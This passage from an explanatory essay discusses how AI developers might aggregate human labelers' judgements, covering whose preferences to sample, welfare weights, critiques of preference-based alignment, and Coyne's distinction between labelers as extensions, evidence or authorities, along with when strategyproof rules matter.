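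The result also depends on whom the operator asks. The median of all five ideals in the office is 4, but the three lowest have a median of 3 and the three highest have a median of 7. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system will affect, and suggest either sampling from them or letting them elect representatives. They add that someone would have to speak for small children and animals. When people disagree strongly, a developer could also build several systems for different groups, but this may divide people unnecessarily and bring the systems into conflict.

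A rule that adds up people's utilities also needs a way to compare them. Wojtowicz and colleagues give each person a welfare weight and justify the weighted sum by a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a measure of what is good for a group must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights. In the earlier example with two labelers, output a was worth 1/2 to each of them, while b was worth 3/4 to labeler 1 and nothing to labeler 2. With equal weights, a is better. If labeler 1's weight is more than twice labeler 2's, b is better, even though neither has changed their report. A rule that counts votes avoids the comparison, but only because it ignores how strongly people feel.

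Some critics doubt that AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what people value and why, and that people can't always rank the things they value on a single scale. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on these standards.

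Negotiated standards would rule out some preferences that a strategyproof rule would follow, such as the pranksters' wish for an offensive chatbot. But the people who negotiate the standards will also disagree, and each may gain by overstating their demands. The critics give good reasons to ask people different questions, but mechanism design would still have to account for strategic answers.

### Which labelers need a strategyproof rule

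Coyne distinguishes three roles that labelers can play. As extensions of the designer, they judge cases the designer has no time for, and should answer as the designer would. As sources of evidence, they help the designer find out what is true, or what a community thinks. As authorities, which Coyne compares to a "mini-legislature", they have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the people it affects. The table applies this distinction to strategyproofness, which matters more in some roles than others.

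| Labeler's role | What an honest answer conveys | What a developer can check it against | Need for a strategyproof rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | What the designer would choose | The designer's own answers | Low |
| Evidence about facts | What the labeler believes is true | Experts, later results, other labelers | Only if labelers have a stake in the result |
| Evidence about a community's views | What the labeler, or the community, thinks | Other surveys of the community | Moderate, and higher once people know how the developer will use the answers |
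| Authority | What the labeler wants the system to do | Nothing independent | High |

A labeler whose job is to apply the designer's judgement should not report their own preferences, so a rule that encouraged them to do so would be a mistake. The designer needs the labeler to imitate that judgement carefully, and can get this with bonuses and golden questions, whose answers the designer already knows. For factual questions, such as whether a chatbot has recommended the right dose of a drug, a strategyproof rule can even do harm. The median rule does so when it ignores which labelers have been accurate before.

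Authorities are different because the developer can't overrule them for giving a wrong answer. Coyne argues that neither the designer's own answers nor agreement among labelers is a suitable test of an authority's judgements. A developer that respects that authority gives up the usual ways of catching misreports, so the rule itself has to discourage them.

Strategic voting is harder to justify among labelers than among legislators. Legislators often vote strategically, and few people think this makes a parliament illegitimate, but legislators know the voting rules and can talk to each other. Labelers who represent the public might also reasonably vote for a compromise to avoid something worse. However, the advantage would go to those who understood how the developer trains its models, and they have no better claim to represent the public than anyone else.

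Developers often leave the labelers' role unclear. Coyne quotes InstructGPT's instructions, which told labelers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One labeler might apply what they took to be company policy, while another followed their own conscience. They could honestly give opposite answers because they would be answering different questions.

Coyne recommends separate training processes for different kinds of judgement. Labelers could act as extensions of the designer on matters of style, as evidence of community standards on offensive language, and as authorities on whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. The developer would then have to decide how much weight to give each process when they conflict, for example when labelers acting as authorities vote for an answer that the community finds offensive. Coyne suggests treating the choice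 of weights as another question of judgement, so the developer would first have to settle whether labelers should decide it and, if so, in which role.
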